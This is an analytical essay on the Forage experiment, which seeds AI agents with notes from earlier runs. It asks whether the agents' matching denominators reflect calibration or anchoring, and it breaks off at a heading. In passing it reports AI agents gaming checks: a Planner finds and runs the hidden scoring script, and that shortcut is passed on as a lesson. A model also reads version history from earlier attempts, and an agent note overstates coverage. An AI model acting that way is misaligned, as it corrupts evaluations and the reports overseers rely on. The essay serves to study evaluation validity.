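# Whether giving AI agents prior knowledge makes separate runs agree, and what their agreement shows

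## Why separate runs of an AI agent give different answers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and code. People give agents tasks such as listing every supplier of a part, gathering every protein linked to a disease, or compiling a product catalogue. A run is one complete attempt at a task. Several runs of the same agent on the same instructions often give different answers, and the spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest answers, can be wide. Giving each new run the notes from earlier runs can shrink the spread, sometimes to zero. The runs may then agree because the agent understands the task better or because they all took their answer from the notes, and identical answers alone don't show which.

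An AI agent combines a language model with a program, called the harness or scaffold, that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a page or running a script, and returns the results. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, therefore treats the two as a single system to test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a chain. The model receives a context C₁, which contains the instructions, and produces a response G₁, which may contain reasoning, text or a tool request. The environment returns a result R₁. The model then produces G₂, which depends on everything before it, as does each later response. The full record of the run is C₁ G₁ R₁ G₂ R₂ and so on to the last step.

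### Where two runs part

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes it as adjusting the probability distribution of the next token. Usually, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if a model is about to write whether a product counts "once" or "twice", the probabilities might be 60% and 40%. At temperature 1 they stay the same, and two runs will choose different words 48% of the time. At temperature 0.5 they become about 69% and 31%. At temperature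 0 the software always picks the more likely word.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, though in principle they should all be the same. The companies that host models process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch and the hardware behind it can change the order in which the machine adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, and when two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, adds that runs can also differ because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

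Tools add variation between runs. A search engine can return different pages for the same query a short time later, and *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models for research tasks, attributes some of the variance between runs to this. Websites also change, fail or block automated visitors. To measure only the variation that comes from the model, an experimenter has to keep the tools' outputs fixed. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by building simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Experimenters cannot do this on the live web. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), which repeats one prompt on a commercial research agent, acknowledges that its design cannot distinguish runs that retrieved different pages from runs that summarised the same pages differently.

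Later steps mostly build on small differences between runs rather than evening them out. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given the same programming task twice at temperature 0: to change a component called the Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the Paginator class, and the other planned to check the Django source code. Either wording was suitable, but the first led to a search inside one assumed file and the second to a search of a whole directory. Each run then continued from the different text its search returned. One run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

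The first page an agent opens can similarly affect how it compiles a product catalogue. One reference page may have a row for each model name, while another has a row for each version of a model. The agent builds its list from the rows on that first page and writes its counting program to fit them. Ten steps later, it has a rule for what counts as a product that it never compared with an alternative.

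*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), which examines a company's document-search system, sorts pairs of runs by where they diverge: the choice of tools or document collections, the searches, the reasoning, the number of retrieval steps, or, if all of those match, the wording of the final text. This scheme helps locate the divergence, but it does not distinguish a run that missed some products from one that used a different definition of "product", since either could begin with a different search.

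### One card or two

In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) asked agents for a complete list of Nvidia's desktop graphics card products released from 1990 to 2024. The task takes more than looking things up, because some cards come with two kinds of memory under one name and the instruction includes no rule for listing them.

Graphics cards sold under one name can differ a lot or only slightly, so it isn't always clear whether to count one product or two. Nvidia first sold the GT 1030 with GDDR5 memory and later also with the slower DDR4. TechSpot put the memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory, at 48 gigabytes per second for the GDDR5 version and 16.8 for the DDR4 version. The DDR4 version is a much weaker card, which is a good reason to count two products. The RTX 4070 also exists in two versions, but there the bandwidth falls only from 504 to 480 gigabytes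 per second, and TechSpot bought the slower version for the same price as the faster one. Nvidia's product page lists both in a single table column, according to heise's *Nvidia launches GeForce RTX 4070 with slower memory*. Counting that card once seems natural. An agent could count one card per name, count one per kind of memory, or split a name only where performance differs enough, which requires a threshold. Xie lists similar doubts, including about cards that computer makers sell under a changed label and cards that come with two kinds of connector.

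A task like this is open-ended: its wording does not settle what would count as complete, so the agent has to. In practice the agent estimates how many items exist to be found. That estimate is the denominator, and it gives the agent a measure of its own progress:

coverage = items found ÷ denominator

Take some invented round numbers. Suppose Nvidia sold 200 cards by name, 40 of which came with two kinds of memory, so that a count by memory version gives 240. Three runs might end like this:

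| Run | Counting rule | Cards found | Denominator | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one per name | 190 | 200 | 95% |
| B | one per name | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| C | one per memory version | 216 | 240 | 90% |

Coverage is the percentage of a run's own estimated total that it found, so it can't be compared between runs with different estimates. Run B has the highest coverage but the shortest list. It never opened the page with the oldest cards, so those cards are missing from both its list and its estimated total, an error that Xie calls denominator blindness. Run C has the lowest coverage but the most entries.

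The denominators differ by up to 60, for two reasons. Runs A and B use the same counting rule but differ by 20 because B searched badly, and more searching would close that gap. Runs A and C differ by 40 because they count different things, and both are right by their own rule. Someone has to choose between the two rules, because more searching would not remove this difference and averaging 200 and 240 gives 220, which is not the number of cards under either rule.

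Runs can also agree by accident. A fourth run could count one card per name but include 40 relabelled cards that only computer makers sold. Its denominator would be 240, the same as run C's, although it used a different rule and produced a different list. A matching total therefore does not show that two runs counted the same things.

Writing the rule into the instruction is the obvious remedy when the person asking knows that a rule is needed. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent has passed a test task, and warns that ambiguous wording adds noise to the scores. This is sound advice for a test with a known answer, but someone asking for a catalogue may not know that memory versions need a rule until a search turns up the GT 1030. Much of what an agent learns during an open-ended task is which questions the instruction left open,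 and that knowledge seems worth passing on.

### Giving a run notes from earlier work

Seeding an agent means giving it notes from earlier work before it starts. A run without such notes is called cold, and the stored collection that seeded runs read is called a knowledge base. In Xie's system, agents write plain-text lessons after each run, and later agents may follow or ignore them. Other systems use skill files, which hold instructions, often with code, for one kind of job. The skill library of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, consists of program functions that worked before. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, treats skills as a setting that an experimenter can switch off. Worked examples in the instructions, known as a few-shot prompt, also seed a model, as do stored memories. In *MemCode* (2026), a design for long-term agent memory, a language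 model writes memories that the system later retrieves to answer questions.

The form of the prior knowledge affects agreement less than its content. A note that a certain website blocks automated visitors saves time but doesn't determine the count. A note that each memory version is a separate product fixes the definition, but the agent still has to count. A note that the total is 240 supplies the answer. One file can hold all three, and the agent then reads them together. Worked examples can also imply a definition. For instance, a sample list with two entries for the GT 1030 indicates that memory versions of a card are counted separately.

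Whether seeded runs are independent also depends on how they share notes. Runs are independent when no run's result can influence another's, directly or through shared notes. For this reason, Anthropic recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment. It reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. But a clean environment doesn't ensure independence when runs share notes. If three runs read the same fixed notes and none adds to them, no run can affect another, though all three share a source. If each run adds its conclusions to the notes before the next begins, the second can read the first one's total and the third can read both, even though each starts with an empty folder and no memory of the others.

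### Reliability, validity and two readings of a match

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are reliable but not valid. They show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on them, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the error. Another set of scales might show 68, 71, 70, 72 and 69 for the same person. These are less reliable, but their average is exactly right.

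Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, applies this pair of terms from psychological testing to agents that repair software. Mehta worries most about an agent that submits a plausible repair on every run but fails each time because it misreads the fault in the same way. Those runs started from fresh copies of the software and shared no notes. A single model's tendencies can be enough to produce a consistent error, so even when runs are independent, their agreement does not necessarily mean they are accurate.

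Validity is harder to define for a catalogue than for a set of scales. A person has a true weight, which a second set of scales can check, but there is no true number of Nvidia cards until someone defines what counts as one card. A valid count here has to be one that is correct under a definition a person could justify for the purpose at hand. There is a strong case for listing the GT 1030 twice in a buyer's guide, but hardly any for doing so in a history of Nvidia's model names.

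Now suppose the notes contain both the rule of one card per memory version and the total of 240, and that three seeded runs all report 240. This agreement could be calibration, meaning that the notes moved the agent's definition or estimate closer to one that a person could justify without relying on the notes. Each run would then have applied the rule, searched, handled the doubtful cards in the same way and reached 240 because the rule yields that total. The agreement could also be anchoring, meaning that the answer moved towards a value or method the agent had seen, whether or not it was right. In that case, each run saw 240 in the notes, added cards until its list reached that length, and stopped. Xie notes that agents may learn the correct scope from the knowledge, or may all stop at the same learned boundary.

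An anchored run can still be right, since the number in the notes may be correct. Anchoring and calibration can also occur together. A run can accept the notes' rule for what to count without question and then count very carefully. Whether that amounts to calibration depends on whether anything besides the notes supports the rule.

With the original notes, a run that does its own counting and a run that fits its list to the notes both report 240. If someone changed 240 to 260 in the notes but left the rule the same, the first run would still get about 240, and might mention the discrepancy, while the second would report 260.

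## The Forage experiment: how notes were passed on and what changed

Xie built Forage, the system behind the graphics-card counts, because agents often report a finished job when most of it is missing. In a test from the first version, a single agent working without Forage showed an extreme case of denominator blindness when it reported 100% coverage after finding 15.9% of the existing items. With Forage, agents found 98.8%.

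Calculating the 15.9% figure requires a nearly complete reference list. The Forage project page provides version 1 only as code and doesn't describe the list or the task, so the figure is hard to judge.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance, gave agents 200 requests for large tables, such as a 533-row table of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and compared each result with a reference table. A run succeeds only if every cell is right and nothing is missing or extra. The best system tested, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, succeeded in 5.1% of attempts. Xie cites this result as outside evidence that agents reach 5.1% coverage while reporting high confidence, but the figure is a success rate and doesn't measure coverage.

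That system did much better on partial credit. Wong and colleagues also scored tables by F1, which combines precision (the share of an agent's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the reference entries that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The o3 team scored 57.3% for single cells and 37.8% for whole rows. Across the benchmark, recall was well below precision, so agents left out more than they got wrong, which supports the concern about incomplete lists. But the scores don't measure how complete an agent thought its table was, so they can't confirm that the agents were overconfident. The annotators also rewrote vague requests until each had one checkable answer, while an agent compiling a list of Nvidia cards has to work from a request that nobody has clarified in this way.

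### One run, round by round

Forage uses two agents. The Evaluator works out what a complete answer would contain, and the Planner collects the data. Each has its own folder and can't read the other's code. For the graphics cards, a round goes like this:

1. The Evaluator looks for evidence of how many products exist, sets a denominator and writes a script that scores a collection against it. A shared document, the contract, tells both agents what format and quality the records need.
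2. The Planner chooses its sources and writes a second script, which gathers the records.
3. A fixed program with no language model in it runs both scripts.
4. The Evaluator examines the results, lists what is missing and changes its denominator if the evidence calls for it. It then stops the run or starts another round.

A run lasts up to eight rounds. On the collection tasks, an agent gets 15 turns per round, where a turn is one cycle of reasoning, using a tool and reading the result.

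The agents work separately so that neither can adjust its work to fit the other's. An Evaluator that saw the Planner's sources might estimate the total from those sources alone. A Planner that saw the scoring script might write its list to pass the script, and during development one Planner did find and run it. Xie excluded those runs from the results and moved each agent into its own folder.

Notes from earlier runs also create a risk that the Evaluator may accept an old total without checking it. From the second round on, Forage prompts the Evaluator with a fixed set of questions before it decides whether to stop. Is the denominator still accurate? Is the evaluation too lenient? The Evaluator also keeps its full history from round to round, so it can see how its estimate has changed. These measures encourage checking, but they don't force the Evaluator to recount from scratch.

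### How lessons reach the next run

After a run, the Evaluator and the Planner separately write down what they learned. Forage saves each lesson as a short text file with a name, a scope (such as "web scraping") and the run it came from. It never overwrites a file. If a later run contradicts a lesson, Forage adds a new version beside the old one, so a mistake stays in the notes along with its correction. The next run's agents receive the stored lessons in their prompt.

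Some lessons are about access to sources. One from the first graphics-card run is that TechPowerUp, a database with about 3,300 graphics processors, blocks automated visitors, so agents should try Wikipedia's pages on each product series instead. Other lessons affect the count. In the same run, the Evaluator expected 254 products and the Planner returned 299 records. The Evaluator had assumed that the GeForce FX series had 15 desktop models, but it had 25. The resulting lesson is to treat a surplus of records as a sign that the denominator, the expected number of products, is too low. This is good advice if the extra records are real products, but duplicates also produce a surplus.

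Xie ran the task six times with Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two Anthropic models in the experiment. The first run had no notes, and each later run could read the lessons of all the runs before it:

| Opus run | Lessons at the start | Denominator, round by round | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 254, 280, 285, 285 | 100% |
| 002 | 8 | 285, 285, 295, 303 | 98% |
| 003 | 22 | 295, 262, 274, 274 | 100% |
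| 004 | 29 | 256, 265, 268, 269 | 100% |
| 005 | 38 | 255, 255, 273, 273 | 100% |
| 006 | 46 | 252, 260, 265, 265 | 100% |

In run 003 the Evaluator revised its estimate down and then up, which suggests that it wasn't only repeating a total from its notes. It first put the denominator at 295. The Planner had put a ready-made product list in its script and added whatever the script could extract from Wikipedia's tables. The list was good, but most of the additions weren't desktop cards, and they included 25 mobile and workstation products. In round two the Evaluator concluded that it had been overcounting and cut the denominator to 262. In round three it decided that it had cut too much and raised the figure to 274, where it stayed. At one point coverage fell from 100% to 88% because the Evaluator had made its scoring script stricter, but it later returned to 100%.

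The final denominators vary less in the later runs, differing by 29 across the first three and by 8 across the last three. Xie attributes this to a better understanding of the domain, and agents in the later runs did write clearer rules. One rule was to merge cards that computer makers had relabelled without changing the specifications, and to count versions with different types of memory separately. Under that rule, the GT 1030 and the RTX 4070 each count twice. Readers can inspect such a rule and disagree with it, which they can't do if they only have a total.

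Every Opus run after the first had notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much six Opus runs without notes would have differed. The final totals also don't show how much each run collected. Run 002 found about 297 products and scored 98%, while run 006 found 265 and scored 100%.

### What changed for the weaker model

Xie ran the same task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test whether the notes would help a weaker model. Six runs started cold, and six were seeded with the lessons from Opus. The instructions and limits were the same in all three conditions.

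| | Opus | Sonnet, cold | Sonnet, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Range of coverage | 98.0–100% | 90.7–96.5% | 92.5–100% |
| Mean cost per run | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
| Mean number of rounds | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Range of denominators | 265–303 | 320–411 | 266–359 |

The savings are the clearest result. With notes, Sonnet needed about a third fewer rounds (4.5 instead of 7.0) and cost 45% less per run. The project page describes this as convergence 1.8 times faster, but 1.8 is the ratio of the costs, and the ratio of the rounds is about 1.6. The six Opus runs that produced the notes cost $30.29 in total, and each seeded run saved $4.27 on average. It therefore takes eight seeded runs to recover the cost of the notes, which is worthwhile for someone who compiles the same catalogue every month but not for someone who needs it once.

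Coverage is harder to interpret because each run divides by its own total. Even the lowest coverage among the cold runs (90.7%) combined with their smallest denominator (320) gives about 290 products, more than the 266 in a seeded run that reached 100%. Xie blames the high cold totals on poor removal of duplicates, which is probably a large part of the explanation, since the cold runs gathered between 406 and 3,743 raw records each, many of them repeated or wrong. But neither group had an outside list to compare with, so the rise from 93.1% to 98.6% shows only that the seeded runs came closer to finishing the job as they had defined it, not that their catalogues were more complete.

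The denominator was 359 at the end of the first seeded run and exactly 266 at the end of runs 004, 005 and 006. Xie calls this the strongest evidence in the experiment. On this interpretation, the notes gave Sonnet a consistent definition of a product, which improved the Evaluator's judgement as well as the Planner's collecting. Opus had reached denominators between 265 and 303, and 266 falls within that range, which supports the interpretation.

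The project page's comparison lists the cold denominators as "320–411 (scattered)" and the seeded one as "266 (converged)", leaving out the earlier seeded runs. Across all six seeded runs, the denominators span a range of 93, slightly wider than the range of 91 across the six cold runs. So the notes did not make the six seeded runs agree more than the six cold ones, but the complete agreement among the last three seeded runs still needs explaining.

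Opus's lessons can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet also had them in seeded run 001, where the denominator was 56 higher than Opus's highest. Xie treats that run as the one in which Sonnet was still learning. Sonnet also wrote its own lessons during the seeded runs, so whether the last three were independent depends on what it had read by then.

Runs 004, 005 and 006 agreed that there were 266 products to find, but their catalogues differed. Run 005's reported coverage was 92.5%, or about 246 products. Its Evaluator put coverage at 89.1% in the worst case, judged this close enough to the 90% target and stopped, although the notes suggested that the Planner could still fill gaps. Runs 004 and 006 continued to near-complete coverage.

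### From parsing tables to starting with a list

Much of the saving came from one change of method. Cold Sonnet usually began by writing a program to extract data from Wikipedia's tables. These tables have merged cells, footnote marks and layouts that vary between generations of card, so the program often put values in the wrong columns, such as the width of a chip's circuits under the chip's name, or a number of processing units under memory speed. Sonnet then spent several rounds on repairs, and gave its strategies names like "full parse", "fix and validate" and "quality hardening".

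In one cold run the scoring script reported 89% coverage in round three. The Evaluator checked the records, found that 88.1% had a date where the product name should be, and revised the coverage to 33.9%. The separate Evaluator was useful here because the Planner had enough records to make the catalogue look nearly finished.

Seeded Sonnet had a lesson from Opus run 003 that advised against starting this way. For well-documented products, it recommended writing a list directly into the collection script and using searches to fill the gaps. That run had reached 96.4% coverage in its first round with such a list. Most of the seeded runs did the same and returned far fewer records, between 226 and 301 each in runs 002 to 006. Their later strategies had names such as "surgical gap fill" and "final two products".

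The advice makes sense for a task like this one, because a model that already knows most of Nvidia's products gains little from reading them out of a badly formatted table. But a ready-made list reflects its author's choices about what belongs on it. If it leaves out cards that only computer makers sold, targeted searches for missing models may never find them. A program that reads a whole table makes more errors, but it can pick up products that nobody thought to look for. The experiment had no outside catalogue to check against, so it can't show how much the cleaner lists lost in this way.

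The three runs that ended at 266 took different steps. One started with a list of 267 products, another started with 254 and added more from web searches, and the third started with 260 and removed duplicates more strictly. Xie takes these differences as a sign that the notes ruled out bad methods without imposing a single good one. The differences do show that the runs did some work of their own, but they were small, since every starting list was within 12 products of the final total.

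### Proteins and proofs

Xie also asked Opus to collect human proteins associated with type 2 diabetes from UniProt, a public database that researchers can search with structured queries. Five of six runs ended with a denominator of 28 and the other with 30. The notes grew from nothing to 42 lessons over the runs, but they can't explain the agreement, because the first run had no notes and already arrived at 28. The run that ended at 30 was the last, with the most notes to read. The database's own disease labels leave an agent much less to decide, so runs agree without notes. There were no Sonnet runs on this task, so it doesn't test whether notes transfer between models.

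The other two tasks are mathematical. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared online. Forage attempted questions 10 and 6. A proof isn't a list of items, so the denominator for these tasks is the number of things the Evaluator decides to check, such as whether a bound is correct or a step is missing.

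Question 10 is about filling in a large, multidimensional table of numbers when most of the entries are missing. One step of the calculation requires solving a system with nr unknowns, where n is the size of one dimension and r is the number of components in the model. A standard solver needs on the order of n³r³ operations, which is a trillion when n = 1,000 and r = 10. The task is to solve the system faster with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly, using only products of the system's matrix with a vector. This requires explaining how to compute those products efficiently, choosing a preconditioner (a simpler approximation of the system that reduces the number of repetitions) and working out the total number of operations.

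Sonnet scored 100% on all six cold runs and all six seeded runs, so the notes could not improve coverage. But they seemed to prevent wasted effort. The Planner ran out of turns without writing usable code eight times in the cold runs and once in the seeded runs, and the mean cost fell from $2.74 to $2.42.

Matching denominators can also hide differences in how strict the tests are, as the Opus runs on question 10 show. Runs 001 and 006 both checked seven things. In run 001, the scoring script mostly searched the answer for keywords and gave it 83.2%. The Evaluator blamed the missing points on the crude matching and stopped. By run 006, the script was running the proposed method and testing its numerical errors, with 31 smaller checks under the seven headings. Xie attributes the stricter tests to accumulated lessons about evaluation. If so, the notes improved the tests in a way the denominator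 doesn't show.

Question 6 was much harder. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines. Assign a number to each point and square the difference across each line. A group S of points is suitable if, whatever numbers are assigned, the squares for the lines inside S add up to at most a fraction ε of the total for all lines. If every point is joined to every other, S can contain up to a fraction ε of the points. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every graph and every ε between 0 and 1, some suitable group contains at least cε times the total number of points.

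Many runs on this question produced nothing, because the Planner used up its available context on mathematical reasoning before it wrote any code.

| Question 6 | Opus | Sonnet, cold | Sonnet, seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced an answer | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Their mean coverage | 97.6% | 97.5% | 89.9% |
| Runs that reached 100% | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With notes, one more Sonnet run survived, but the survivors' mean coverage fell from 97.5% to 89.9%. Xie attributes the fall to a selection effect, in which runs that attempt the deepest proofs are the most likely to run out of context and drop out of the average, leaving mostly simpler attempts. On this account, the additional runs that survive with notes took approaches shallow enough to fit in their context, and their lower scores pull the average down.

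This may account for part of the fall but probably not all of it. If four of the five seeded survivors had matched the four cold survivors' mean of 97.5%, the fifth would have needed a score of about 60% to bring the seeded mean down to 89.9%, but the lowest seeded score was 71.5%. One more low-scoring survivor also wouldn't reduce the number of perfect scores from three to one. With six runs per condition, chance could easily explain the rest. So could stricter marking, since each Evaluator wrote its own tests. In one seeded run, the Evaluator disproved a proposed construction by checking it on a graph with five points, and in another it caught an inequality that the Planner had applied in the wrong direction. A lower score after checks like these may be worth more than a perfect score from an Evaluator that misses such errors.

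Xie did not compare the proofs with the official answers and described those answers as unavailable, but Abouzaid and colleagues had posted their solutions to all ten questions on 13 February 2026, and added them to the March version of their paper, a month before the Forage results appeared. An expert can now check the answers from Forage's runs. A first check on question 6 would be simple, because an answer has to argue either that the constant exists or that it doesn't. Further checking takes judgement. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that a correct proof may differ from theirs, and they say that human experts have to do the grading.

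*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers treated the first ten questions as an informal experiment and did not grade the submitted solutions, so there is no official score to use instead. The 100% scores for questions 6 and 10 therefore mean that the answers passed tests written by another agent in the same run. Forage's agents could also search the web, so in any run after the authors' solutions were published on 13 February, they could have found those solutions there.

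## Whether the matching runs in Forage were independent

The last three seeded Sonnet runs all ended with a denominator of 266, which Xie takes as evidence that the notes calibrate "evaluation itself". Xie writes in the abstract that the result suggests this, and in the conclusion that it demonstrates it.

How much the match shows depends on whether any of those runs could read another's total.

### Why the notes might have improved the count

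The notes did contain counting rules, including rules for relabelled cards and memory versions. A seeded Evaluator could write these rules into the contract in round one, before the Planner had collected anything, whereas a cold Evaluator first had to find out that such cards existed.

According to a note from seeded run 005, one list began with 256 ready-made records. The Planner then added seven records for cards that came with a different chip, type of memory or connector. The last three additions were cards that the Evaluator had named as missing, namely other memory versions and one version made for computer manufacturers. All ten additions are doubtful cases that a counting rule has to settle, so the agents may well have been working through a rule.

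The three matching runs also started from lists of different lengths, and 266 falls within the range of Opus's totals. Agents don't always repeat a total that earlier runs reached. Opus's last protein run ended at 30 after five had ended at 28.

### What the later runs could read

Xie calls the three runs independent because each started without a session (an agent's record of its own reasoning and tool use) from an earlier run. But run 006 could still read run 005's conclusions if they were in the notes.

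The note from run 005 suggests this happened. Its name is "three_round_completion_at_266_confirmed_again_v2", and the agent that wrote it described 266 as stable across runs. Forage adds "v2" when the knowledge base already holds a note of the same name, so an earlier note had 266 in its name too. The earlier note may have come from run 004, or from the other agent in run 005, since both agents write notes after a run. Either way, the word "again" implies 266 was already familiar.

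Run 006 provides more direct evidence. Its Evaluator wrote that 266 "matches prior-run convergence confirmed in multiple independent knowledge-base entries". No Opus run had a denominator of 266 in any round, so those entries can't be reports of Opus's totals and almost certainly came from earlier seeded runs. The Evaluator called them independent, although the agents that wrote the later entries could probably read the earlier ones.

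According to Xie, the seeded runs produced 106 notes. That count alone doesn't show that later runs read them, since the cold runs produced 60 notes even though they were designed to start without any. The 106 may include the 54 lessons inherited from Opus, which would leave 52 new ones, or about nine per run.

The failed runs on question 6 of the mathematics task are more informative. Opus's sixth run had 28 notes available, and the third seeded Sonnet run had at least 45. On the three tasks where Xie charts the growth of the notes, Opus never added more than 14 in one run. At that rate, Sonnet would have received at most 42 notes from Opus on question 6, so some of the third run's notes probably came from the first two seeded runs.

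For the graphics cards, run 004 probably reached 266 and recorded it, run 005 read that record and added its own, and run 006 read both. This is an inference from the note's name, the Evaluator's explanation and the number of notes. Xie's project page links to a code repository, and a saved copy of the notes available at the start of each seeded run would confirm or refute the inference. If it is right, only run 004 could have reached 266 without first seeing it in the notes.

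The run 005 note does not contain a precise definition of a product, although Xie says it does and describes the note as the mechanism behind the match for that reason. The note gives the total, the number of records after each round and the kinds of card that the agents added. A reader could gather that some memory versions count separately, but not which ones, or what to do with a relabelled card. The total is much easier to reuse. It may also be the first thing an agent sees, because Forage puts a catalogue of the notes into each agent's prompt, and this note's name includes the total, 266.

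The note also conflicts with the published results. It reports 100% coverage for run 005, but the results give 92.5%, the lowest of the seeded runs. It describes the first 256 records as 97.3% of the final denominator, but 256 is 96.2% of 266 and 97.3% of 263. The Evaluator's denominator may have been 263 at the time and risen to 266 when it named three more cards, or the note may come from a different run. If the label is correct, run 006 inherited a note recording 100% coverage from a run that had found only about 246 of the 266 products.

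Errors like this would matter more under Xie's proposal for a later version, which would give notes more authority once repeated runs have confirmed them. Xie cites the 266 result as an example of such confirmation. If the confirming runs had read the total first, each repetition would give the total more authority without adding any evidence. Xie compares the notes to legal precedents and warns of a similar problem, that the system turns into self-citation when the party that writes the precedents also judges whether they apply.

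### How Opus arrived at its range

Xie's main argument for calibration is that 266 falls within the range of 265 to 303 that Opus discovered independently. But only the first Opus run worked without notes. It ended at 285, and the second run opened with the same estimate. The last three runs copied less directly. They opened at 256, 255 and 252, each 14 to 21 below the previous run's final total, and then worked upwards.

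Even so, the final totals drifted down, from an average of 287 in the first three Opus runs to 269 in the last three. Xie explains that early runs counted broadly and included some computer makers' versions, while later runs developed criteria for what to leave out. That could be an improvement or just a habit carried from one run to the next, since a strict exclusion in the notes lowers every later total whether or not it is justified. A second series of six Opus runs, again starting without notes, would show whether Opus tends towards 269 or can settle on a different total.

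Sonnet received the notes from all six Opus runs, including the results of this drift. Opus's last total was 265, and Sonnet settled on 266. This suggests that Sonnet followed the notes closely, which is the purpose of seeding, but the runs that supplied the notes can't provide an independent check on them. Falling within Opus's range is also a weak test, because any of the 39 whole numbers from 265 to 303 would have passed.

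Seven runs in the experiment started without notes, one by Opus and six by Sonnet. Their totals range from 285 to 411, all higher than 266. The Sonnet totals don't support 266, but they don't show that it is too low either, because poor removal of duplicates probably inflated them.

### Three runs or six

Xie reports a spread of zero for the seeded runs by including only the last three. The figures for Opus and cold Sonnet include all six runs. Xie also gives each spread as a percentage of the lowest total, and the same calculation works for the groups that the comparison leaves out:

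| Runs | Denominators | Spread | Spread ÷ lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, all six | 265–303 | 38 | 14% |
| Opus, last three | 265–273 | 8 | 3% |
| Sonnet cold, all six | 320–411 | 91 | 28% |
| Sonnet seeded, all six | 266–359 | 93 | 35% |
| Sonnet seeded, last three | 266 | 0 | 0% |

Adding runs can widen the gap between the highest and lowest totals but never narrow it, so a group of three tends to show a smaller gap than a group of six. Comparing all six seeded runs with all six cold ones also has a weakness, because the spread depends only on the two most extreme runs. One of the seeded extremes is run 001, at 359, which alone may account for most of the 93.

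Xie treats run 001 separately because it was the "learning-curve run". But every run starts a new session, so the last three runs could learn from run 001 only by reading its notes. If they did, there is a good reason to look at them separately, but they were not independent. If they read only Opus's notes, no seeded run could influence another, but then run 001 started from the same position as the rest and should be included in the spread.

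If the notes passed from run to run, the six seeded runs are one sequence rather than six separate tests of seeding. A second sequence from the same Opus notes might have settled on 274 or 281 and then repeated that total just as consistently.

### One set of notes for both agents

Xie separates the two agents partly because a Planner that knows the Evaluator expects 110 items may stop at 110. A note that gives a total of 266 creates the same risk, because both agents can read it before they start. The Evaluator can then set its denominator at 266 and the Planner can aim for 266 records, and their agreement will look like a successful check.

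During development, a Planner ran the hidden scoring script. Forage saved the shortcut as a lesson that the script checks for a certain item, so the item should be there, and later runs inherited this advice. Xie then introduced separate folders, but notes can still pass on what an Evaluator concluded. Although each agent draws lessons only from its own history, Forage stores both agents' lessons in one collection, so an Evaluator's total can reach the next run's Planner.

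Forage also requires the Evaluator to base its denominator on something other than the run's own results, which for a collection task means an outside source such as a site map, an archive index or a database count. Run 006's Evaluator may have consulted such sources, but the reason Xie quotes is agreement with earlier notes. Those notes came from the same system doing the same task, so they are a poor substitute for an outside source.

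### The same list against different totals

Suppose a run collects 266 valid records and stops. Its coverage would depend on which of the experiment's totals it used:

| Denominator | Runs that ended there | Coverage of 266 records |
|---|---|---|
| 266 | last three seeded Sonnet runs | 100% |
| 285 | first Opus run | 93% |
| 303 | highest Opus total | 88% |
| 320 | lowest cold Sonnet total | 83% |
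| 359 | first seeded Sonnet run | 74% |
| 411 | highest cold Sonnet total | 65% |

Lowering the denominator from 320 to 266 raises coverage by 17 percentage points without adding any cards. Seeding raised Sonnet's mean coverage by only 5.5 points, so a change in the standard could easily produce a difference that large.

Xie acknowledges that coverage isn't directly comparable between runs, and therefore also reports the denominators. But one of the main results in the abstract is that cold Sonnet's coverage was 6.6 points behind Opus's, and seeded Sonnet's was 1.1 points behind. Both figures come from subtracting percentages of different totals.

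Seeding also mostly lowered the totals compared with cold runs, which is worrying because Forage exists to address the problem that agents tend to underestimate how much there is to find. Better removal of duplicates probably explains some of the drop, but an Evaluator that used too narrow a definition would also produce a lower total, and its run would then report high coverage.

The count could be a little low. In the note on TechPowerUp's barrier, Opus estimated that Wikipedia covered about 95% of the site's consumer desktop cards. If 266 were a complete count from Wikipedia, TechPowerUp would have about 280. This is only a rough indication, because the seeded runs also searched elsewhere, and an agent that couldn't open TechPowerUp had no good way to measure the overlap.

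A person could solve the puzzle that TechPowerUp uses to block automated visitors, and compile a reference list from the site. If the list followed a written rule for handling memory versions, connectors and relabelled cards, it would show how close 266 is to the correct count under that rule. The experiment can't show whether 266 is better than 285 or 303 without such a list.

### The author's concession and the safeguards

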